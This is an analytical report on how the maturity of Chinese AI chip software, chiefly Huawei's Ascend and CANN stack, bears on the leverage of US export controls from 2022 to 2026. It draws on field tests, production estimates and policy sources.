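# Chinese AI chip software and the leverage of chip export controls

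## Chips, software stacks and export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. The United States wants to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can put into frontier models, which have military as well as civilian uses. China has responded in part by making its own chips. Huawei sells the leading line, called Ascend. Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and the chip arms of Alibaba and Baidu make others.

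An AI chip, or accelerator, specialises in the matrix arithmetic of AI models. It is useless without a software stack, the layers of code between the model and the chip. Engineers who worked with Huawei's Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025 complained about this code. *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, a 2025 article by McMahon, quotes a developer who called the work "a road full of pitfalls" and a commenter who thought Huawei's software would need until 2027 to mature. The software has improved since. Better code lets China get more work out of the chips it already owns, without importing more. How much this weakens export controls depends on what the software does, so it helps to follow one calculation from the model to the chip.

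### From a line of Python to an Nvidia chip

Large models spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Most AI developers work in PyTorch, an open-source framework. To multiply the inputs `x` by `W`, a matrix of weights (the numbers the model learned in training), they write `y = x @ W`, which does not refer to any chip.

PyTorch turns the line into a call to one of its internal operators and checks where the two matrices are stored. If they are in an Nvidia chip's memory, PyTorch sends the call to Nvidia's code. This routing is the framework connection, and PyTorch includes it for Nvidia chips. As McMahon points out, PyTorch's developers test and tune new features on Nvidia chips first, and the standard installation is set up for those chips.

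The call goes to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of ready-made kernels for matrix arithmetic. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. The library has many kernels for multiplication alone. They all give practically the same answer, but they divide the work differently, and some are much faster than others depending on the shape of the matrices, the number format and the generation of chip. If no ready-made kernel fits well, a compiler can produce one. PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, writes kernels while the program is running and often fuses several operations into one, so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back.

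The driver, the software layer closest to the hardware, then puts the kernel in a queue, and the chip executes it. The kernel copies the matrices piece by piece from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor, into a small, fast store next to the arithmetic units. It multiplies the pieces and writes the result back to HBM.

`W` is often too big for one chip, so engineers split it across several. Each chip multiplies its own part, and a communication library such as Nvidia's NCCL combines the partial results over the links between the chips. When the finished model goes into service, engineers add a serving engine such as vLLM on top of this software to group users' requests and manage the memory they need.

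Nvidia's proprietary part of the software stack is called CUDA. According to McMahon, Nvidia released it in 2007 as a way to write scientific programs for graphics cards in the familiar syntax of C. The company made it free but kept the source code closed, and sent staff to help researchers adapt their algorithms. In 2012 researchers used CUDA to train AlexNet, an early landmark of deep learning, and most AI code since then has been written first for CUDA. The result is lock-in, which means dependence on one supplier because switching would take time or money or reduce performance. A team that leaves CUDA usually has to rewrite large portions of its code and use less mature libraries. It also loses the help of the many users who have already encountered the same bugs.

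### The same line on Ascend

On a Huawei machine, the programmer loads an adapter called torch_npu and moves `x` and `W` to the Ascend chip. The line itself doesn't change. The adapter maps PyTorch's operators onto kernels in CANN, Huawei's software stack for Ascend, through an extension point that PyTorch reserves for outside hardware. Because such adapters are kept outside PyTorch's main code, nobody automatically tests changes in that code against them, so an update can break them. A Huawei engineer acknowledged this problem at a PyTorch meetup in Shanghai in 2024.

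The components below the adapter largely correspond to Nvidia's. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes CANN as a runtime, a library of operators, a graph compiler (which prepares a whole sequence of operations together) and HCCL, the communication library. The hardware is different. Each Ascend core has a "cube" unit for matrix multiplication, a vector unit for element-by-element work such as additions, and an engine that moves data between the levels of memory. A kernel has to keep all three busy. CUDA kernels run only on Nvidia's chips, so developers have to rewrite each one for Ascend.

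| Layer | What it does | Nvidia | Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving engine | Groups users' requests and manages memory | vLLM | vLLM-Ascend, a plugin |
| Framework connection | Routes PyTorch's operators to code for the chip | Part of PyTorch | torch_npu |
| Kernels | Carry out single operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN and others | CANN operator library |
| Compiler | Produces or combines programs for the chip | Nvidia's compilers, TorchInductor | CANN compilers |
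| Communication library | Moves and combines data between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Runtime and driver | Reserve memory and launch kernels | CUDA runtime and driver | CANN runtime (ACL) and Ascend driver |

Huawei has long had a kernel for plain multiplication, but newer or rarer operations cause trouble. The inference software that Yu used had no counterpart to TorchInductor. Its kernels came from the library or were compiled beforehand, and anything they did not cover ran more slowly, one operation at a time. Combinations of features caused worse problems. Yu had to apply twelve patches to the serving plugin to get two demanding models running on a machine with 16 Ascend chips. Several of the faults had gone unnoticed because the plugin's reference setup never split a model into successive stages on different chips. This example covers only one machine and one family of models, but it shows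 why an engineer can face weeks of work even when PyTorch runs on Ascend.

### How the load changes from training to use

An AI model goes through three phases. Pre-training is the long first training run on a large corpus. Post-training is a shorter run that teaches the model skills such as following instructions or reasoning through problems. Inference is running the finished model for users. Matrix multiplication takes up most of the time in all three phases, but the shapes of the matrices differ, which changes which part of the chip is the bottleneck.

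During inference, a model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a single user, each token requires the chip to multiply the model's weight matrices by one row of numbers. A matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 134 million bytes. Multiplying it by a row of 8,192 numbers takes 134 million operations, and the chip has to read the whole matrix, so it performs about one operation per byte. Nvidia's H200 can read 4.8 trillion bytes a second and perform roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. The reading therefore takes 28 microseconds and the arithmetic a seventh of a microsecond, so memory bandwidth limits the speed and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

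Serving engines group users so that the chip can read the weights once for the whole group. With 128 users, the chip performs about 124 operations per byte read. An H200's arithmetic and memory are in balance at roughly 206, so memory is still the limit. When the chip reads a long prompt, it can process all the tokens together, and arithmetic becomes the limit.

Pre-training resembles prompt processing, but with more operations per byte moved. Multiplying 8,192 tokens by the same matrix at once takes 1.1 trillion operations and moves about 400 million bytes, or some 2,700 operations per byte, so a kernel that keeps the matrix units busy is very valuable. Communication also becomes a heavy load, because a large run spreads over thousands of chips that work on different pieces of text and must pool their corrections to the weights before the next step. For a model with 100 billion weights,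 at 2 bytes per correction, that is 200 billion bytes at every step. One slow link can hold up the rest, and a dead chip can stop the run, so the quality of HCCL and of the software that restarts a run after a failure matters far more in pre-training than in a service on a single machine.

Much post-training now uses reinforcement learning, which combines inference and training. The model generates many attempts at a task (inference), a grader scores them, and the chips update the model's weights (training). The software then copies the new weights back to the chips that generate the attempts. The serving and training code have to work together, and their numerical results have to agree closely, or the model learns from attempts that its current weights would not have produced.

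For these reasons, success in one phase is weak evidence of success in another. McMahon recounts that in early 2025, reports emerged of a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 (a smaller model trained to imitate the large one) running on Ascend chips. DeepSeek had trained the full R1 on Nvidia chips. The reports were accurate, but they didn't show whether an Ascend cluster could have done the training.

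### The controls, 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of commercial goods, software and technology with possible military uses. It released the first AI chip rules on 7 October 2022, covering advanced computing chips and computers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The main test covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. According to the Washington think tank CSIS (2025), the Bureau itself believed that such chips gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

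The October 2023 update dropped the link-speed test and covered both chips (Caixin Global, 2025). The chip rule took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Bureau issued these as "interim final" rules, which it can enforce before the public comment period ends. *Export Controls* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says one aim was to prevent stockpiling.

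On 2 December 2024 the Bureau extended the country-wide controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* lists this first among eight major changes. The extension hurts Chinese chip makers directly because they need HBM for their own accelerators. Exporters had until 31 December to comply for some items, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

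In 2025 the argument was about the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for China to fit under the 2023 limits. It was slow at arithmetic, with around 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but its memory could move 4 trillion bytes a second, so it was better suited to generating answers for users than to pre-training. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China needed a licence, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use (NVIDIA, 2025). By July the government was issuing licences. In August it said it would take 15% of the proceeds, but Fortune (2025) reported at the end of the month that no regulation had followed and that Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China for the quarter.

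A much larger change followed on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export H200-class chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. The exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer as a result, and shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before they are exported. Applications can still be refused under case-by-case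 review, so the rule does not determine how many licences are granted.

All of these rules concerned where chips go, so a Chinese company could still rent time on Nvidia chips that somebody else owned in, say, Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud did not fall under the EAR. But exporters already needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies outside China with a Chinese parent, as BIS (2026) reminded them in guidance from May 2026.

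The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule released on 16 November, narrows that gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12 million, roughly 760 H200s. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter meets reporting conditions. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers from restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, and it formally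 repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

The whole rule took effect on publication in the Federal Register, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this happened on 19 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licences. However, the rule gives those 90 days, which run to 17 February 2027, only to data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to such companies and want to continue. Some shipments already on their way have a separate 30 days.

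The rule came out as President Trump was leaving to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Beijing did not retaliate immediately. It extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Beijing is waiting to see how Washington enforces the new restrictions.

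All of these rules are based on hardware quantities: operations per second, bytes per second and numbers of chips. Software changes how much computing the same hardware delivers, which raises three questions. Do the controls become less effective as Chinese software matures, and which parts of their leverage (what Washington can deny, delay, make more expensive or bargain with) would weaken first? How much should better software change an estimate of China's total computing power, when the number of chips is also uncertain? And could the United States control the software too, when much of it is open source and anyone can download it?

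## What the controls are meant to deny, and how much of it depends on software

People who disagree about whether Chinese software weakens the controls often assume different aims for them, and Washington has had several. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) describes the goal of the 2022 rules as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions to H200 sales to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding American capabilities or supply. The drafters of the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule also wanted to lock other countries into American AI infrastructure before China had enough chips to offer an alternative, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025).

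It helps to separate four kinds of leverage:

- Quantity: the total computing power that China can have.
- Efficiency: the extra chips, electricity, time and engineers that each result costs.
- Dependence: the ability to threaten to withdraw something that Chinese developers rely on.
- Markets abroad: the American position in other countries, which a working Chinese alternative would challenge.

Suppose that CANN and the other Chinese software stacks become as good as CUDA overnight, for every model and every phase of work. China's chips, factories and memory supplies stay the same, and so do the American rules. The software improvement would affect the four kinds of leverage very differently.

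### Quantity

A cluster's effective compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak rate, the share of that peak that goes into the model's own calculations, and the share of time in which the cluster makes lasting progress. Software can raise only the two shares, and neither can exceed 100%, so growth beyond that limit requires more chips or better ones. If Ascend clusters now get half as much out of their peak as Nvidia clusters do, closing that gap through software would double their effective compute. If they get two thirds as much, closing it would add 50%.

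Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined peak compute of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. McGuire made a similar comparison, with a median case and a deliberately aggressive one. The table shows Huawei's chip output and its total peak compute as a share of Nvidia's.

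| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 chips, under 3% | 1 million chips | 2 million chips, 1% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 chips, 5% | 2 million chips, 4% | 4 million chips, 2% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips, under 4% | – |

Both sources use advertised peak rates and deduct nothing for bad software, so these percentages already assume perfect software. Huawei's real share today is probably lower, and perfect software would raise it to about 4%. Epoch AI now believes Huawei's 2025 production roughly matched McGuire's aggressive case, which he thought was double the highest public estimates. McGuire underestimated the number of chips, but even the higher number leaves Huawei with a very small share.

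The speed of generating text depends more on memory bandwidth than on peak arithmetic. Huawei does a little better on bandwidth, with Epoch AI's figures implying that its 2026 chips together have 5% to 6% as much as Nvidia's. The choice of serving engine can also change throughput greatly. Epoch AI cites tests in which a rack of Nvidia GB300s produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one engine and 9,228 with another, at the same speed for each user. A better engine might therefore make a badly served model on Ascend several times faster. But Nvidia's customers have the fast engine too, so this doesn't raise Huawei's share above what its hardware allows.

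Perfect software would make Ascend chips usable for training, an important change that the total doesn't show. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from a team of Huawei engineers. The chips were useless for that job, whatever their specifications. If they could be used for training, Chinese labs would no longer have to save their scarce Nvidia chips for it.

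But software cannot produce memory or factory capacity. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate use Chinese-made HBM. Half of the total use slower memory, and most of the rest use stockpiled foreign HBM, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is already running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026).

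China also gets a good deal of its computing power from Nvidia chips, which already run CUDA and would gain nothing from a better CANN. If a third of a country's effective compute came from domestic chips, doubling what they deliver would raise the total by a third, and only once. McGuire estimates that computing power for frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a doubling equals about six months of growth.

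### Efficiency

Some of the extra cost of working with Chinese chips comes from software and would disappear at once if the software problems were solved. Engineers would stop patching serving plugins, training runs would fail less often, and fewer chips would sit idle. Idle chips were a serious problem in early 2025, when Gregory Allen's CSIS paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cited a Chinese magazine's finding that Ascends were the AI chips most likely to be underused in China, because few useful models ran on them.

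The rest of the cost comes from the chips. Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak 4-bit arithmetic of Huawei's Ascend 950. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the high-bandwidth version of the 950 and about $40,000 for the B300, so a dollar spent on the B300 buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic but the same memory bandwidth. These ratios are rough because the price of the Huawei chip is a guess. Even with perfect software, a Chinese company would still pay a heavy premium for training and for processing long prompts, and perhaps none for generating text.

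Huawei's high electricity use is also mostly a hardware problem. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, cites estimates that Huawei's systems need two to four times as much energy for equivalent output. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking many more of them. Better software would reduce the waste, but the chips would still be made with an older manufacturing process.

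A test of the older Ascend 910C gives an idea of how much of the shortfall comes from software and how much from hardware. DeepSeek reportedly found that the chip delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in inference, and McGuire points out that it has 80% of the peak arithmetic. If software caused the whole difference between those two figures, perfect software would raise the chip's performance to 80% of an H100's. That would close half of the gap, and the other half would remain because the chip is weaker. This split is only rough, because McGuire compares the chip with the H100 in one passage and the H200 in another, and those two have the same peak arithmetic but different memory.

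One software obstacle would remain for a while. Each lab would still have to rewrite, once, the code it had written for Nvidia's chips, and the best labs have a lot of it. DeepSeek tuned its models in PTX, a language one level below CUDA. CSIS compares leaving CUDA with Google's move from TensorFlow on Nvidia chips to JAX, its newer framework, on its own chips. That move took two to three years to produce significant results, and Google supported both for a long time afterwards. Part of the delay came from waiting for JAX to mature, which the thought experiment removes.

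Software for Chinese chips affects the gap between China and the United States differently from the more economical models that made DeepSeek famous. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes such models, along with software optimization, as China's response to the higher costs that the controls imposed. DeepSeek published its methods, and CSIS notes that American labs can apply them to many more chips. A faster Ascend kernel helps only people who own Ascends, so it does narrow the gap, up to the hardware's limit.

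### Dependence

The threat to withdraw CUDA is stronger the harder CUDA is to replace. Bruegel describes how it becomes harder to replace over time. Developers tune their code for Nvidia's chips because those chips are so widely used, and the growing stock of tuned code attracts more developers. If CANN were just as good, a Chinese lab that lost access to CUDA would spend a few months or years porting its code and then carry on. Washington could still cause problems for owners of existing Nvidia chips, for example by cutting off software updates. But it would lose almost all of this kind of leverage, because the rest of the industry would no longer have to fear losing its software tools.

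A shortage of chips is different from dependence on CUDA. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, Tencent's president told investors that it "sets everyone back in China". An analyst cited by Kok and colleagues estimates that Chinese companies get about 30% of their AI computing power from data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected that capacity to equal about a million H100s at the end of 2026, which is more than Huawei's output for the year. Perfect software would not restore any of the lost capacity. If Tencent received the same computing power on Chinese chips and its engineers could carry on as before, then the damage was a loss of quantity. Only the trouble they would have in switching counts as dependence on CUDA.

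China's dependence on Nvidia has also been shrinking, even though Chinese chip software is still imperfect. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* reports that Nvidia's share has since fallen to practically zero. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called this a "horrible outcome" for the United States because it breaks the reliance on CUDA. But the near-zero share covers only new sales. Chinese companies still use Nvidia chips that they bought earlier or rent, so they will keep writing software for CUDA even without new sales.

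Beijing is partly responsible for this. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China even though it received some licences, and Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the Chinese government withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic performance as an H100, so those chips equal about two thirds of the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026. If Beijing is refusing that much during a shortage, it either values independence highly or hopes to bargain for something better. McGuire thought bargaining explained an earlier refusal of the weaker H20. Either way, Washington gains little leverage by threatening to withhold chips that Beijing won't let in.

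Each chip that the United States withholds reduces China's computing power but also gives Chinese developers another reason to leave CUDA. That second effect is the main argument for continuing to sell.

### Markets abroad

A data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf currently has little reason to choose Ascend, because its customers' code runs better on Nvidia. If Ascend's software were as good, the buyer would compare price, performance, delivery dates and political conditions. Nvidia could afford a price war, with chip margins that Bruegel puts at 70% to 80%. But Washington can attach conditions to chip exports because buyers have no good alternative, and if a working Chinese stack were on offer, each condition would give them a reason to consider it.

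Chinese models could bring in the first foreign customers for Huawei's Ascend chips. Bruegel points out that DeepSeek has engineered its models, which anyone can download, to run on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. A foreign company that already uses one on Nvidia hardware would have less to change if it tried Ascend.

But Huawei would need chips to sell, and it can't fill its orders at home. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. Alibaba has since announced large investments abroad, but it warned in November 2026 that the new American rules could affect some of its expansion plans (ABC News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026). American guidance also warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world without authorization would violate US export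 controls, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Just say no to Huawei Ascend*. Even with perfect software, Huawei would therefore have very few chips to sell, and its customers would face a legal risk. How soon the software mattered would depend on Chinese chip production.

### What McGuire, Bruegel and CSIS disagree about

McGuire's argument is about quantity. He holds that Huawei's weakness shows that the controls are working. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment keep SMIC at an older manufacturing process, and the Ascend 950 has a lower peak rate than its predecessor, the 910C. He calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, and he opposed selling them. Sales on that scale haven't happened. Better Chinese software does little to weaken this argument, because McGuire had already assumed that Huawei's chips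 deliver their full advertised performance.

Bruegel is mainly concerned with dependence and markets abroad. It describes a competition between whole stacks of hardware and software, in which Nvidia's lasting advantage rests on CUDA as well as on its chips. Huawei has open-sourced CANN and made it possible for developers to keep using PyTorch when they switch chips, and the export controls help give it a captive market. Bruegel concludes that if Chinese companies catch up with CUDA "even only within their domestic market", the durable American advantage will narrow, though it calls the outcome uncertain. It doesn't estimate how much computing power China would gain. Nothing in it contradicts McGuire's percentages, and the two articles are compatible up to this point.

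CSIS argued in early 2025 that controls could at best slow Huawei and SMIC, and that even very aggressive ones would not give American labs a lead of more than a year or two. It expected China to have millions of Ascend chips within one or two years, and Epoch AI's figures for 2025 and 2026 add up to 2.3 million. But CSIS thought the controls had gained time in two areas: China's chips were weak, and its software ecosystem had problems that would "likely take years to sort out". DeepSeek's engineers had reportedly reached a similar view of CANN. Perfect software would remove the second delay at once, so the thought experiment weakens CSIS's case more than McGuire's. CSIS's other main judgement holds up better. It thought the American advantage was moving from software secrets, which leak, to chips and data centres, which are easier to protect.

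The main disagreement is over what happens later, when other things start to change. Bruegel thinks a protected home market can sustain Huawei's software until it matures. Epoch AI describes how the hardware could improve too, as Chinese labs push Ascend to its limits and Huawei uses what it learns about the bottlenecks to make the next chip better. In an early sign of this, Huawei gave up scarce space on the 950 to support CUDA's style of programming. If this process goes far enough, the controls will have helped to build the competitor that McGuire says does not exist. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who expect tighter controls both to restrict advanced computing and to speed up the move to domestic chips.

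The other dispute is over how long the shortage will last. McGuire expects no change in the foreseeable future. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds little current or historical evidence that a performance gap created by export controls persists for long. Epoch AI's projections fall between these views but are much closer to McGuire's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM over Huawei's domestic supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while the arithmetic Nvidia gets from each gigabyte grows from about three times Huawei's to nine times. Even if Chinese memory production expands far faster than most analysts expect, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output.

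## How to test whether a chip's software is mature

Estimates of when Huawei's software will catch up with CUDA depend on what counts as catching up. A software stack can serve one model well and crash on the next, so a verdict has to be specific to the job, chip, software version and people who did the work. The six tests below run roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
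|---|---|---|
| A known model runs | The stack has some way to carry out each of the model's operations | Whether the answers are right, and whether the service survives a heavy load |
| It gives correct outputs | The kernels and communication are sound for the inputs tried | Long outputs, rare inputs, other combinations of features |
| It runs at a competitive speed | The chip is worth using for that service | Other models and other loads |
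| A new architecture works within days, without the vendor's engineers | Outsiders can program the chip themselves | Training |
| Post-training works | The serving and training code work together | Large clusters and long runs |
| Pre-training on thousands of chips runs for weeks | The stack can do a frontier lab's heaviest job | What the run cost, and whether other labs could repeat it |

### A known model runs: Yu's field study

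In the first test, an engineer follows the documentation to install the released software, loads a public model and sends it real requests, listing every change to the code and every feature that had to stay off. Few people have published such a list for a Chinese chip, but Yu, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, did so in July 2026.

The study covers two workloads on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips of 64 GB each. Both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. In the first workload, a compressed version of about 300 GB graded twenty AI models' answers to questions about values and safety, with tens of thousands of prompts for each model. In the second, a 540 GB version with an added image encoder answered questions about pictures. The software could split each matrix across at most eight chips.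 The grading model fitted on eight, so two copies ran side by side. The vision model was too large for eight, so its early layers ran on eight chips and its later layers on the other eight.

Yu's twelve patches to Huawei's serving plugin fixed separate defects in the code that loads models, runs them and handles attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones). In one case, the plugin set aside memory for attention only if the model was labelled as text-only, so the vision model started normally and crashed on its first real prompt. A worse fault corrupted the output without giving an error. Where the first eight chips handed over to the second eight, the code merged several parallel streams of numbers into one and then copied it back out.

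The study sorts the problems into eight classes:

| Class of limitation | Symptom | Workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Missing operations and features | Crashes at startup or on the first real prompt | Twelve patches, reapplied at every start |
| Fragile splitting across chips | Two speed features clashed with image input | Both switched off |
| Faults inside kernels | Crashes under sustained load | Automatic restarts, lighter load |
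| Immature graph compilation | The engine's own warnings of hangs and memory exhaustion | Vision model run one operation at a time |
| Unstable advanced features | Speculative decoding changed its name between versions and ignored some settings | Switched off in the safest setup |
| Low ceiling on load | Total throughput fell above about four streams of requests | Load held at four |
| Poor diagnostics | Repeated 60-second stalls with no stated cause | Outside health check every 30 seconds |
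| Fragmented ecosystem | A setup worked only with one combination of version, patches and settings | Everything frozen at known versions |

Image input clashed with sequence parallelism, which divides a text's intermediate results among the chips, and with a fused kernel that combines communication with the routing of tokens to experts. The crashes under load came with error codes 507015 and 507035 and a message that a memory address was out of range. They began inside Huawei's compiled kernels, so debugging them from the serving software was impractical.

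Once patched, the vision model scored 57.8% on 900 questions from MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions with images, and 48.0% on 1,730 questions from the harder MMMU-Pro. These scores matched or beat those of the same model in its original framework.

The study covers one author's experience with one machine and one line of the serving engine, vLLM-Ascend 0.13, and it includes no training. The models rely heavily on the least mature parts of the stack, and Yu expects later releases to fix several of the defects. The chip is also older than the Ascend 950, which is Huawei's flagship for 2026, according to Epoch AI. The study shows that the work was hard, but it has no Nvidia machine for comparison, so it doesn't show how much harder the work was than on CUDA.

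### Correct outputs, and why operator coverage misleads

To test correctness, an engineer gives the same inputs to the new chip and to a trusted reference, such as an Nvidia machine, and compares the results layer by layer. Small differences are normal because chips add numbers in different orders and round differently, so the engineer has to choose a tolerance. One common check accepts a result if the error is at most 0.01 plus 1% of the expected value. If the right answer is 0.005, a broken kernel that always returns zero will pass. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that this tolerance lets some incorrect kernels through.

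Benchmark scores are a much coarser check. A score on 900 questions has a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, so a fault that lowered the vision model's score by a point or two could go unnoticed. Comparing the two systems' answers question by question would catch more. The test also made the model answer without reasoning first, so small errors could not build up over thousands of tokens. Yu gives no accuracy comparison for the grading workload. The scores do rule out gross corruption in the vision model, which an earlier fault had caused.

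Having several working ways to run a model is a better sign of mature software than having no bugs, since Nvidia's software has silent errors too. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) describes one in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own serving engine. One of the engine's kernels could handle only rows of 4,096 numbers, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses rows of 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that had blocked such calls, and for more than a week the engine's default settings produced invalid text without crashing. Nvidia's customers could easily switch to the open-source engines vLLM and SGLang, which already ran the model well on the same chips.

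A chip vendor may advertise the share of PyTorch's operators that its stack covers, but this figure usually counts an operator as covered if any implementation exists, even an incorrect one. AI can quickly write kernels to fill gaps in coverage, but those kernels can compile and still be incorrect. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), which used Nvidia chips, 64.2% of one system's kernels compiled but only 10.8% were correct. *AscendCraft* (2026) did far better on Huawei's chips by having the AI write in a simpler structured language and then translating the result. Of 52 kernels, 98.1% compiled and 90.4% were correct, compared with 13.0% correct for a model that wrote Ascend code directly.

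Correct kernels can still be very slow. The most accurate language model in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) got 92.0% of operators right, yet no language model reached more than 10.7% of the speed the hardware allowed. A coverage percentage gives a rare operator the same weight as one that runs in every layer. It also misses failures that appear only when features are combined, and these caused most of the problems in the field study. A more useful figure is the share of a real model's running time that the chip spends in correct, well-tuned kernels.

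### Competitive speed, and models designed for the chip

A fair speed comparison uses the same model, number format, and prompt and answer lengths on both chips. It also fixes the speed that each user gets, because a chip can usually produce more text in total if each user waits longer. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip Comparison*, Nvidia's H200 produces 370 tokens a second and AMD's MI300X produces 263 when each user receives 13 tokens a second. At 19 tokens a second per user, the figures are 344 and 130, so the H200's output rises from 1.4 to 2.6 times the MI300X's. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Nvidia and AMD chips with rivals such as Google's TPU and found that the best choice also changed with model size and text length.

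Speeds measured with speculative decoding also need care, because they depend on the prompts used. In speculative decoding, a small part of the model guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in one step. If the full model accepts two guesses, the step yields three tokens. If it accepts 1.5 on average, as it might on a customer's real prompts, the step yields 2.5 tokens and the same chip is a sixth slower. Huawei publishes the time per step and lets users calculate the speed from their own acceptance rate, an approach Shan and colleagues praise.

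They also wrote in June 2026 that they had measured Huawei's chips and planned to publish a comparison with the H200 and B200 in the same test setup. That comparison would be far better evidence than the ones companies and the press usually quote, where more than the chip differs.

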